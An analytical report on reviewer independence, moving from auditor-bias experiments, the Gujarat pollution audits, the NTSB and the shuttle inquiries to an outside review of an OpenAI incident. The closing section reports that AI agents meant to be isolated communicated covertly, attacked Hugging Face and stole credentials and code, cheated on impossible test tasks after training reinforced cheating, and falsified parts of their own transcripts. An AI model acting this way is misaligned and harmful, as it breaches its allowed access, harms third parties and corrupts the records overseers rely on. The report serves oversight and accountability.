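Bans on shares and consulting remove some of an auditor's reasons to favour a client. Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that the auditor's relationship with the client is itself enough to cause bias, because people deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial. Moore and colleagues, including Bazerman, reported three experiments on this idea in 2010.

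The first study recruited 139 professional auditors from a Big Four firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle, such as how much income a shop should record this year from selling lifetime memberships. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the others that they were working for an investor who might buy its shares. Those assigned to the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor. The auditors' own figures also tended to favour the side they were assigned to, but the difference was not statistically significant.

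Eight percentage points is a large gap for a change of a few words on a questionnaire, especially as these auditors had reason to be careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. However, the problems had no agreed answers, so the experiment cannot show which group was closer to the truth, and the auditors working for an investor may have been too strict.

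The other two experiments had a benchmark: eight professors of accounting and finance had valued an invented company at $14 million. Each experiment had 112 participants, recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers, who negotiated the sale of the company in groups of four. The buyer and the seller each had an agent who advised them on the price, and all four read the same two-page report. Each agent then privately gave the experimenter an estimate of what the company was really worth, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the professors' figure.

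In the first of these two experiments, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Some agents earned a flat $9, some earned more if their side got a better price, and others depended on their client for a bonus afterwards. The pay arrangement had no significant effect on the private valuations, and even agents with a flat fee leaned towards their client. Agents knew that their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

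The second experiment paid every agent a flat fee and varied how well they knew their client. Some never met the client, some only exchanged papers with them, and others spent a few minutes getting acquainted first. The sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations than the buyers' agents ($16.5 million compared with $11.3 million). The bias was $1.4 million among agents who never met their client and $3.5 million among the others, but with so few agents this difference could be chance. The agents were also overconfident, since 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' valuation and only 25% were.

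A fee that does not depend on the findings, such as the one Apollo Research charges, is therefore probably not enough to make a reviewer neutral. A reviewer hired by the laboratory may still think of it as their client, and having someone else appoint the reviewer could weaken that feeling. But these agents had a more partisan job than any auditor. They had advised their client before giving a private valuation, and Moore and colleagues accept that some may simply have wanted to stay consistent with what they had already said.

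### Reputation, lawsuits and changes of auditor

None of the participants risked punishment for a biased judgment, which accountants who defend the present system consider a serious omission. An audit firm that approves false accounts can face lawsuits from investors and may lose its reputation and its other clients, so it should be unwilling to risk its business to please one company. The profession can also point to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, which says that in 2025 only one of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed led a company to correct its published accounts.

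Moore and colleagues acknowledge that audit firms have incentives both to please clients and to avoid lawsuits, but see no reason to expect these to balance. Pleasing a client brings an immediate reward, whereas a lawsuit is distant and uncertain. The low number of corrections is only partly reassuring, because a company corrects its accounts when someone finds an error, and an auditor who gathered too little evidence may have missed one. Andersen had a strong reputation to lose and still approved Enron's accounts.

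The evidence on firm rotation is mixed. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s, with a maximum of three terms of three years each. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), Mara Cameran and colleagues found that companies' reported earnings were less reliable in a new auditor's first three years than later, perhaps because the auditor was still learning the business. In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2016), Cameran and other colleagues found that auditors were less willing to allow optimistic accounts in their final term, when they could no longer hope for reappointment. An incident reviewer who could not work for the same laboratory again might also be stricter, but each review would leave one fewer qualified person to review that laboratory in future.

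Studies of auditors who move to a client also disagree. Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams found in 2004 that companies with a former partner of their audit firm among their officers or directors made more of the unusual accounting adjustments that can make profits look better. A year later, Marshall Geiger and colleagues found little evidence that accounts were worse at companies that had hired finance staff from their auditor. Partners are more senior than most of these recruits, which might explain the difference. It is also hard to know what the same companies would have reported if they had hired someone else.

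### The pollution audits of Gujarat

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence on changing who appoints and pays the auditor. In 1996, the state's High Court ordered plants likely to pollute heavily to send the state regulator an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to be certified, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

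These safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors must have skipped the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use against polluters.

Duflo and colleagues tested a different system over the audit years 2009 and 2010. The regulator approved the changes and took part in the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The trial covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit. A random draw put 233 of them under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

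- Random assignment: the researchers decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- Central payment: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Back-checks: engineering colleges measured a random 20% of each auditor's readings again, typically ten days later and without warning. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
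- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading, and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks. This put all the pollutants on one scale. They averaged the results for six measures of water pollution and for three air pollutants, and then combined the two averages:

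accuracy score = (average water difference + average air difference) ÷ 2

An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks scored zero, and one who reported too little pollution scored below zero.

#### False reports under the limit

At the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants met it, but 59% of the surprise checks were over the limit. The auditors' figures clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without attracting attention. The surprise checks showed no such cluster, so it did not come from plants cleaning up just enough to comply.

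| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how much more often auditors reported compliance than back-checks found it | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Across all pollutants, the new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% and false reports just under the limit by 69%. Auditors still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the back-checks found.

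Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the same firms reporting more accurately, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

#### Changes in emissions

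About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured the plants' actual pollution. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

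The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and generally remained over the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports changed plants' behavior only where the regulator was likely to act on them. An AI lab may similarly ignore an accurate incident report if no regulator, customer or investor will respond to it.

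The researchers tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They also warned that two years may be too short to judge the system, because the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

#### Why no single reform gets the credit

Every plant under the new system had random assignment, central payment and back-checks, so the comparison between the two systems measures only their combined effect. Separating the three would have required some plants with only central payment, others with only back-checks, and so on, and 473 plants were too few for that.

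Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations under the new system when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But this compares one year with the next and doesn't rely on the random draw, so something else could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system became more accurate after one of the surprise checks at the end of the trial. Higher pay alone can't explain the results, because audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra income either way and were honest only under the new one.

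The parts of the reform may also depend on one another. Duflo and colleagues argue that without back-checks, an auditor could take a bribe on top of the higher fee. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract business even with some risk of a back-check. And a randomly assigned auditor who was paid too little could not afford to take the samples. The Gujarat experiment therefore does not prove that a central fund is enough to make AI incident reviews independent.

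#### From readings to judgments

Duflo and colleagues present their Gujarat trial partly as a test of the claim that auditors' ties to clients make impartiality impossible, and it shows that better incentives can overcome such ties. But the auditors were inventing numbers and presumably knew it, so the trial can't show whether the same incentives would correct a sincerely biased reviewer, like the agents who misjudged the company's value even though they were paid to get it right.

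Back-checks also worked because two competent people measuring the same chimney should get similar answers. After an AI incident, a second reviewer could similarly reread a random sample of transcripts and count how often the first had missed or misdescribed an agent's action. But competent reviewers can disagree about whether managers were negligent, so a bonus for agreement on that question would mainly reward guessing the back-checker's opinion.

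### When there are few reviewers to choose from

Gujarat had enough auditors for random assignment. Between 34 and 42 firms worked on the plants each year, and more firms volunteered for the new system than it needed. The engineering colleges formed a separate group that never competed for the same plants. Auditing for large listed companies is far more concentrated. At the end of 2024, the Big Four audited about 80% of the American stock market by value, according to the PCAOB.

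With so few firms, independence rules can exclude most of the alternatives to a company's current auditor. Suppose a bank uses one of the four as its auditor, has another design its financial systems and pays a third for valuations. If it has to change auditor, only the fourth is free of conflicts, and that firm knows it has no competition. The bank could end one of the other contracts first, but it would need to plan the change years ahead. After an AI incident there is no time for that, so an evaluator who has just advised the laboratory cannot become independent in time for the review.

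Choosing an auditor outside the Big Four may reduce audit quality. According to Flook, inspectors in 2025 found deficiencies in 34% of the BDO audits they reviewed and 33% of Grant Thornton's, compared with between 5% and 13% at each of the Big Four. The Center for Audit Quality cautions against using these rates to rank firms, because inspectors focus on risky audits rather than a representative sample. Still, a gap this large would worry a company that wanted a less familiar auditor.

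Having so few large audit firms also makes them harder to punish. The closure of Andersen reduced the Big Five to four, and another closure would leave many large companies with hardly any choice of auditor, so a regulator may hesitate to impose a penalty that could destroy a firm. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a concentrated market can strengthen auditors' incentive to protect their reputations, but they add that recent American history shows this incentive is not always enough without oversight.

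Three agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, dominate the grading of how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that suggest this payment affects the ratings. John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams within one agency that judged the same complex debt products. The team that monitored ratings after issue was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

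Borrowers can also get a flattering rating from honest agencies by shopping around. Suppose that each agency's rating is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of one grade. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and the borrower sees every rating before choosing one to publish, the published rating will on average be too high by:

| Agencies consulted | Average error of the best rating |
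|---|---|
| 1 | 0 grades |
| 2 | 0.56 grades |
| 3 | 0.85 grades |
| 4 | 1.03 grades |

No agency in this example is biased, and the error comes entirely from the borrower's choice among them. In this one respect, having fewer agencies to choose from does less harm. A laboratory that sounded out three evaluators about an accident and hired the most sympathetic would benefit in the same way, and checking that evaluator for conflicts of interest would not reveal the problem.

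In 2008, the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge borrowers upfront for ratings. An agency paid upfront has less to lose by giving an unwelcome grade, but the borrower can still choose among agencies. Random assignment would remove that choice, and in 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain kinds of debt. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never set up such a system.

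## Accident boards and inquiries commissioned by the organisation under review

A company can choose its auditor or credit rating agency, but an American airline cannot choose who investigates its crashes. The law gives that job to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency separate from the aviation regulator. The NTSB still has to rely on insiders, because the people who best understand an airliner usually work for the company that built it. It lets them help establish the facts but keeps them out of the analysis. The inquiries into the two space shuttle disasters mixed insiders and outsiders in other ways. OpenAI hired a law firm to review its board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

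### The party system

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has about 400 employees to investigate some 2,000 aviation accidents a year and 500 on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. It copes partly by making the companies involved "parties" to the investigation. After an air crash these usually include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, takes part by law. The NTSB chooses the other parties, and admits only organisations with expertise it needs.

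The guidance attached to NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, the form that party specialists sign, describes how a major investigation works:

1. The investigator-in-charge, an NTSB employee, opens with a meeting near the accident site. Everyone present states their employer and usual job. The companies' specialists sign an agreement to withhold nothing, and certify that they are not there to prepare for a lawsuit.
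2. The investigator-in-charge sorts the specialists into groups, for example on engines or maintenance records. An NTSB investigator chairs each group.
3. Members take whatever they find to the chair first. They need permission to tell colleagues outside the investigation, and only the NTSB may give findings to the press.
4. Before leaving the site, every member signs the group's notes. A member who still disputes something writes the objection into them.
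5. The chair turns the notes into a factual report. Group members comment on a draft, but the chair does not need their agreement.
6. The parties may submit their own view of the causes and remedies, with copies to all the other parties. NTSB staff then do the analysis themselves.

In the final step, the NTSB's five board members, whom the President nominates, vote on the staff's draft and can change it (NTSB, *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident*, 2024). They meet in public, and the parties may not speak to them during the meeting.

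The rules bar lawyers, insurers and claimants' representatives from serving for a party. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a company should also avoid sending anyone who was directly involved in the accident, where practicable. The system amounts to recusal from particular tasks, so a Boeing engineer may help take apart a Boeing rudder but has no say in deciding whether the rudder caused the crash.

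Facts and analysis are not entirely separate, since somebody has to decide which parts to test. The NTSB makes that decision itself. It can also subpoena documents and witnesses, enter the site and copy any relevant record. A party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must give the NTSB its findings. A reviewer investigating an incident at an AI laboratory would want to see any internal post-mortem, but without such powers might not learn that one existed.

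The arrangement is also meant to save time. A manufacturer with engineers on site learns of a dangerous defect at once and can start fixing it, with the investigator's permission, long before the final report. The same would apply to a laboratory with a security hole.

### RAND's criticism

In December 1999 the NTSB was awaiting a study of itself by RAND, a research institute. Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) describes the cases that had made the party system controversial. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, killing 230 people, investigators wanted to know whether heat from the air-conditioning units could have filled the centre fuel tank with flammable vapour. Boeing said it had no studies on this, but it did have one. Obtaining it took three years and involved a Senate subcommittee chairman and a freedom-of-information request. Boeing blamed a miscommunication between its commercial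 and military divisions.

Norman Mineta, a former congressman who had overseen the NTSB, defended the system by arguing that everyone in it has a conflict of interest. If the manufacturer tries to blame the pilots, the airline and the pilots' union will object. A mixed panel is meant to cancel out bias in the same way, but this works only where the parties' interests are opposed. After a United Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in 1991, Boeing and United found another 737 with rudder problems and did not tell the NTSB until they had run their own tests. Nobody on the team had a reason to expose them. Victims' families would have had one, but the NTSB does not admit them. Cynthia Lebow, RAND's study director, opposed admitting them because she thought that lawyers would rush to sign up clients and that families lack the technical expertise.

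Companies also behaved well at times. Boeing's own tests later showed that the 737's rudder could jam, and the company reported this to investigators although the repairs cost well over $100 million. But Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator, said that party members delayed or shaded information "all the time".

The NTSB, the organisation under review, commissioned RAND's study. Its chairman, Jim Hall, ordered the study at a cost of $400,000 and praised the party system in a speech a month before it came out. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) agreed that the system "works well under most circumstances", but warned that its conflicts of interest could damage an investigation or appear to. They also worried about the NTSB's capacity. Lebow had told Congress that staff were working 52 hours a week, and 40% of the most experienced staff said they were getting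 no training. Investigators who fall behind the technology have to trust the parties more, because they no longer know what to ask for.

Flight International reported that RAND called the NTSB "insular" for not using experts in universities and other agencies. RAND wanted these experts to be full participants in the investigating groups. According to Kahl (2001), in *The Book Shelf*, RAND also suggested letting outsiders such as claimants ask the NTSB to reconsider a finding when a lawsuit turned up new evidence. That would matter because a federal appeals court has ruled that judges cannot review the NTSB's findings on cause, as Kreindler's *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review* explains.

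Seven years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* found that the NTSB had made a formal agreement with NASA and regularly consulted academics, but still kept these outside experts in a supporting role. The U.S. Code's *Chapter 11* does allow for a more independent panel. If an air accident raises a substantial question of public safety, the NTSB can set up a special board of one NTSB member and two members of the public appointed by the President.

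#### Pressure on the board members

Companies kept out of the analysis can still lobby the people who vote on it. When an Airbus operated by American Airlines crashed in New York in 2001, investigators had to weigh the design of the rudder controls against the airline's pilot training. Ellen Engleman Conners, who chaired the NTSB, said that Airbus and American both put board members under intense pressure. The board then split over the staff's draft, and the majority reordered the causes to put more weight on Airbus's design and less on American's training.

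The Congressional Research Service gives an innocent explanation, that the new order of causes better matched the report's recommendations. Engleman Conners maintained that lobbying had delayed investigations but never changed a result. However, two members dissented publicly, and a small bias would be hardest to detect in a judgment like the order of causes. The public could at least compare the staff's proposal with what the board adopted.

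The government can also put pressure on board members. The White House removed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in 2025. In March 2026 it fired another member, Todd Inman, alleging misconduct that Inman denies, according to PBS. Fortune (2026) notes that such dismissals from independent agencies were extremely unusual until 2025. Also in March 2026, John DeLeeuw joined the board from American Airlines, where he had been a managing director responsible for safety. His experience is relevant, but such a recent tie would call for recusal if an American Airlines accident came before him soon.

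### The sanction against Boeing

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 Max 9. Boeing signed the NTSB's party agreement two days later. In March the NTSB reminded the company to keep investigative information confidential. On June 25 Elizabeth Lund, Boeing's senior vice president for quality, nonetheless discussed the accident at a press briefing and speculated about its causes.

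Within two days, the NTSB wrote to Boeing's chief executive to complain that some of what Lund had told reporters was inaccurate or new to the investigators, and that the rest included facts not yet public (NTSB, 2024). The briefing had also portrayed the investigation as a search for the individual responsible for the door plug. The NTSB does not assign blame to individuals, but a company under investigation might well prefer the public to think about one careless worker.

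NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) states that Boeing kept its party status but lost access to the information the investigation was producing. The NTSB said it would subpoena Boeing to appear at a hearing in August, where Boeing, unlike the other parties, could not question anyone. It also informed the Justice Department. Swezey's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information* reports that Boeing said it deeply regretted the comments and had meant them to make clear its responsibility for the accident.

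The NTSB had considered removing Boeing from the investigation altogether. It did not say why it decided against this, but an investigation of a Boeing factory would be hard to complete without Boeing's engineers. Even a federal agency depends to some extent on the company it is investigating for access. The NTSB could still punish Boeing by no longer sharing evidence with it, because Boeing remained obliged to supply evidence to the NTSB. A private reviewer who fell out with a laboratory in the middle of an investigation could not rely on a similar obligation.

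### Challenger and the Rogers Commission

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA began to investigate itself, but within a week President Reagan had appointed a commission under William Rogers, a lawyer and former secretary of state. Its 13 members varied widely in how close they were to NASA. Sally Ride was still a NASA astronaut, and Neil Armstrong, the vice-chairman, was a former one. Donald Kutyna was an Air Force general who had worked on the military's use of the shuttle. Joseph Sutter had led the design of the Boeing 747. Richard Feynman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, had no career in spaceflight to protect.

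The commission relied on NASA engineers for much of the technical work. When it found that the decision to launch might have been flawed, it asked NASA on February 15 to keep everyone who had taken part in that decision off the internal investigating teams, where they could until then have been investigating their own conduct.

The cause was a leak in a joint of one of the booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to close the joint, but the morning was unusually cold, and cold rubber is slow to spring back into shape. On February 11 Feynman demonstrated this at a televised hearing by squeezing a piece of O-ring in a clamp and dipping it in iced water.

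In his 1988 memoir, Feynman wrote that Kutyna had given him the idea in a telephone call, mentioning that he had been working on a carburettor. Feynman later learned that Kutyna had got the idea from an astronaut, whom Feynman did not name. After Ride died in 2012, Kutyna identified her as the source. He told Popular Mechanics in 2016 that Ride had silently handed him a NASA document as they were walking, with figures on how O-rings stiffen in the cold. Kutyna thought that Ride and whoever had given her the document could lose their jobs if it were traced to them. So he invited Feynman to dinner, showed him a carburettor in the garage, and wondered aloud whether its O-rings had anything to do with their problem.

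The two men remembered the setting differently, and Kutyna was speaking thirty years later. If the story is right, the mixed panel worked because its members had different things to lose. Ride could get the document but felt unable to present it. Feynman, who could speak freely in public, would not otherwise have known that it existed. A panel made up only of outsiders would have had to know what to ask NASA for.

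The commission might well have reached the same conclusion without Ride. On February 9, the New York Times reported on NASA's internal warnings about the seals. The next day, Allan McDonald of Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, told the commission in a closed session that the company's engineers had opposed launching in the cold. McDonald was also an insider, and his career suffered after he testified.

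Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers' estimates were closer to 1 in 100. By his own account, he threatened to take his name off the final report unless it included his comments on this gap, and the commission printed them as an appendix. Someone who hoped to work with NASA again would have found it harder to make that threat.

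### Columbia and the board that NASA appointed

After Challenger, NASA prepared a plan for investigating any future disaster. When the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on February 1, 2003, again killing seven people, NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, activated the plan the same day. This quickly set up an investigation board led by a retired admiral, Harold Gehman. But NASA had written the board's charter, supplied its support staff and was to receive its report. Most of the first members were military officers and officials whose posts the plan had specified, and one, Scott Hubbard, ran a NASA research centre.

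Members of Congress complained that such a board could not be independent, and some wanted a presidential commission instead. O'Keefe revised the charter several times in the following weeks. The board gained the right to hire its own staff and to publish its report without NASA's approval. It also gained members from outside the government, including the physicist Douglas Osheroff, the space historian John Logsdon and Sheila Widnall, an aerospace engineer and former Air Force secretary. Ride, who had left NASA long before, also joined and became the only person to serve on both shuttle inquiries. Gehman separately asked O'Keefe to remove managers who had been responsible for Columbia's flight from the teams supporting the board.

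The board still had ties to NASA after these changes. The Orlando Sentinel reported that NASA was paying the board's civilian members as federal employees, which exempted the board from a law on open meetings. About 400 NASA engineers supported the board's work, along with about 120 of the board's own staff.

The report, published in August 2003, was still severe. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken the heat shield on the left wing. The board held that NASA's organisational culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam. The shuttle programme's manager had at first publicly doubted that foam could do such damage. Hubbard, the only serving NASA official on the board, oversaw the test that showed it could, in which a piece of foam fired at a wing panel made a hole about 16 inches across. A rule against all NASA employees would have excluded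 him, although he knew the agency and had none of his own decisions under review, since he did not work for the shuttle programme.

Nobody knows whether the board would have written a less severe report without the new charter. Gehman and most of the first members stayed to the end. The revisions may have mattered more to the appearance of independence, by making it harder for NASA or its critics to dismiss the result. In 2005 Congress passed a law requiring the President to appoint an independent commission if NASA lost another crewed spacecraft.

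### The WilmerHale review at OpenAI

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company agreed to bring him back. Most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. The settlement included an investigation of what had happened.

Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, ran the review as a special committee and hired the law firm WilmerHale. Adam D'Angelo, who had voted for Sam Altman's dismissal and was still a director, was not on the committee. His absence removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but Taylor and Summers had got their seats through the settlement that reinstated Altman. A finding that he should not have been reinstated would have reopened the crisis they had joined the board to end.

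According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with the former directors. It found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It concluded that the board had been entitled to dismiss him but that his conduct had not required it, and that the directors had acted too fast and without giving him a chance to respond. It also found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the decision. OpenAI announced that Altman was rejoining the board on the same day it published the summary.

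OpenAI did not publish a full report. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman, said in response that they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. Two months later they complained in The Economist that OpenAI had offered few specifics to support the conclusion and had not let employees, the press or the public see the report. Both had been under review, so they were not neutral, but their complaint about publication is easy to verify and does not depend on who was right about Altman.

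Companies have good reasons to keep such reports private. Witnesses speak more freely in confidence, and publication can waive attorney-client privilege. The Columbia board also promised witnesses confidentiality, but it published its analysis and much of its technical evidence. Readers of OpenAI's summary cannot tell which of the 30,000 documents supported the finding on safety, or whether any contradicted it.

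### Comparing the inquiries

WilmerHale examined a quarrel about candour and management, while the other inquiries looked for the causes of a physical accident. Their conclusions are therefore hard to compare. Their terms are easier:

| | NTSB | Challenger | Columbia | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the investigators | A permanent agency | The President | NASA | Two OpenAI directors |
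| How they got evidence | Subpoena, entry to premises | The President's order to agencies to cooperate | NASA's cooperation | OpenAI's cooperation |
| Who wrote the analysis | The agency's staff | The commission | The board | WilmerHale |
| Who controlled publication | The agency | The President | The board, after the charter changed | OpenAI |

Neither METR nor Redwood could compel OpenAI to produce anything, so in that important respect their investigation of the Hugging Face attack was closer to WilmerHale's than to an NTSB inquiry. People who call for an AI accident board mostly want it to have the powers in the first column, but it would also need the staff. The NTSB had 416 employees in September 2025, down from a peak of 445 in the 2024 fiscal year, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*. Even with that many employees, it still borrows its specialists from the industry.

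The inquiries with more control over their own reports published more, which is close to true by definition and does not show that they were more accurate. The shuttle inquiries had wreckage, film of the launch and a watching public, any of which might have led a less independent panel to report frankly too. The cases are so few, and differ in so many ways, that almost any feature could explain why some reports were franker. Nobody assigns inquiries to accidents at random, as the Gujarat researchers did with auditors, and the cause of an accident is seldom measured independently.

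The known failures are also an unrepresentative sample. Boeing's fuel tank study became a scandal because it eventually came out. A company that successfully hid such a study would appear in the record as cooperative.

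## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents that it had meant to keep apart. The agents found ways to communicate, and by METR's count about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems and obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

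Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a thorough review with external advisers and oversight from its Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations to its board. On July 29 OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research, and their three investigators started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worked under a contract with METR. Both organisations published the report, but a single team produced it, so it counts as one investigation rather than two that agree.

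### What the reviewers could ask and publish

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. It told the reviewers that a model had first gained administrator access to the affected internal software on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The reviewers' data supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside the scope of their review. Fortune gave the period as July 7 to 13, which is narrower than the agreed period but close to what the reviewers examined, since virtually all the transcripts they read date from July 7 or later.

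The seven questions were chosen jointly. METR had already published a list of what an investigation like this should cover, and six of the questions closely resemble items on it. The agreement left out three topics from the list: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, whether the nature of the test had contributed.

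The reviewers answered that the test had contributed to the incident. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the way the instructions require, and agents given an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. The question was reasonable and the answer was fair, but reviewers who are allowed to examine the test's role and not the training's will give a lopsided account of the causes, even if they are honest.

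OpenAI itself disclosed some of what the investigation's scope left out. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post summarising OpenAI's technical report, says that a training run behind the main model had reinforced increasingly complex forms of cheating, which may have contributed to the incident. So OpenAI does not seem to have narrowed the scope to hide its training from the public, but as a result no outsider checked what it said about that training.

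As usual, METR took no fee, but it did get free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. This probably gave METR little incentive to favour OpenAI, because the free use went into analysing OpenAI's own data and METR made no money from it. The reviewers depended more on how fast OpenAI let them use the models. OpenAI at first let them process 40 million tokens a minute (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write), then 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. Without those increases, they could not have analysed the evidence in the time they had.

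OpenAI also had the right to remove any information that was not already public, except an outline of the scope and terms of the reviewers' work. To protect its intellectual property, it let them quote the agents' reasoning word for word in only thirty places. Their private report had contained over a hundred such quotations, and they paraphrased some of the rest. They marked the important redactions, one of which concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

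OpenAI commented on the drafts four times between August 2 and August 24. Its comments went beyond redactions, and in response the reviewers corrected errors and changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI could therefore prepare its own report knowing what the reviewers would publish on the same day. The reviewers never saw a draft of that report, although their investigation had informed it.

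### The return visits

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first gave the reviewers about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and added about 200 when they asked for more. It had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the reviewers could not tell what the others contained. They received the full record of the agents' message board only late on the last day. In their first draft, on August 1, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

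On August 3 the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for a much broader set of records. They also offered to continue with the records they had, provided they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble the broader set. It invited the investigators back on August 5 and 6 to ask how it had compiled the existing records.

On that visit the reviewers checked how complete their transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could find the agent behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. If the review had ended on schedule, it would have relied on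 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and that held less than a third of the relevant evidence.

The reviewers put this limitation in their second draft, on August 7. OpenAI then invited them back for August 15 and 16 and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. This time the reviewers traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and judged that six more came from agents in the set. By the usual calculation for a sample of 100, the true share of messages from these agents is unlikely to be much below 95%.

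Comparing the transcripts with the message board was a good check, and other reviewers could copy it. The two matched, but OpenAI had supplied both. The reviewers saw no sign that OpenAI had edited the transcripts, but they otherwise relied on its word. The agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments, and the reviewers could not rule out better-hidden changes.

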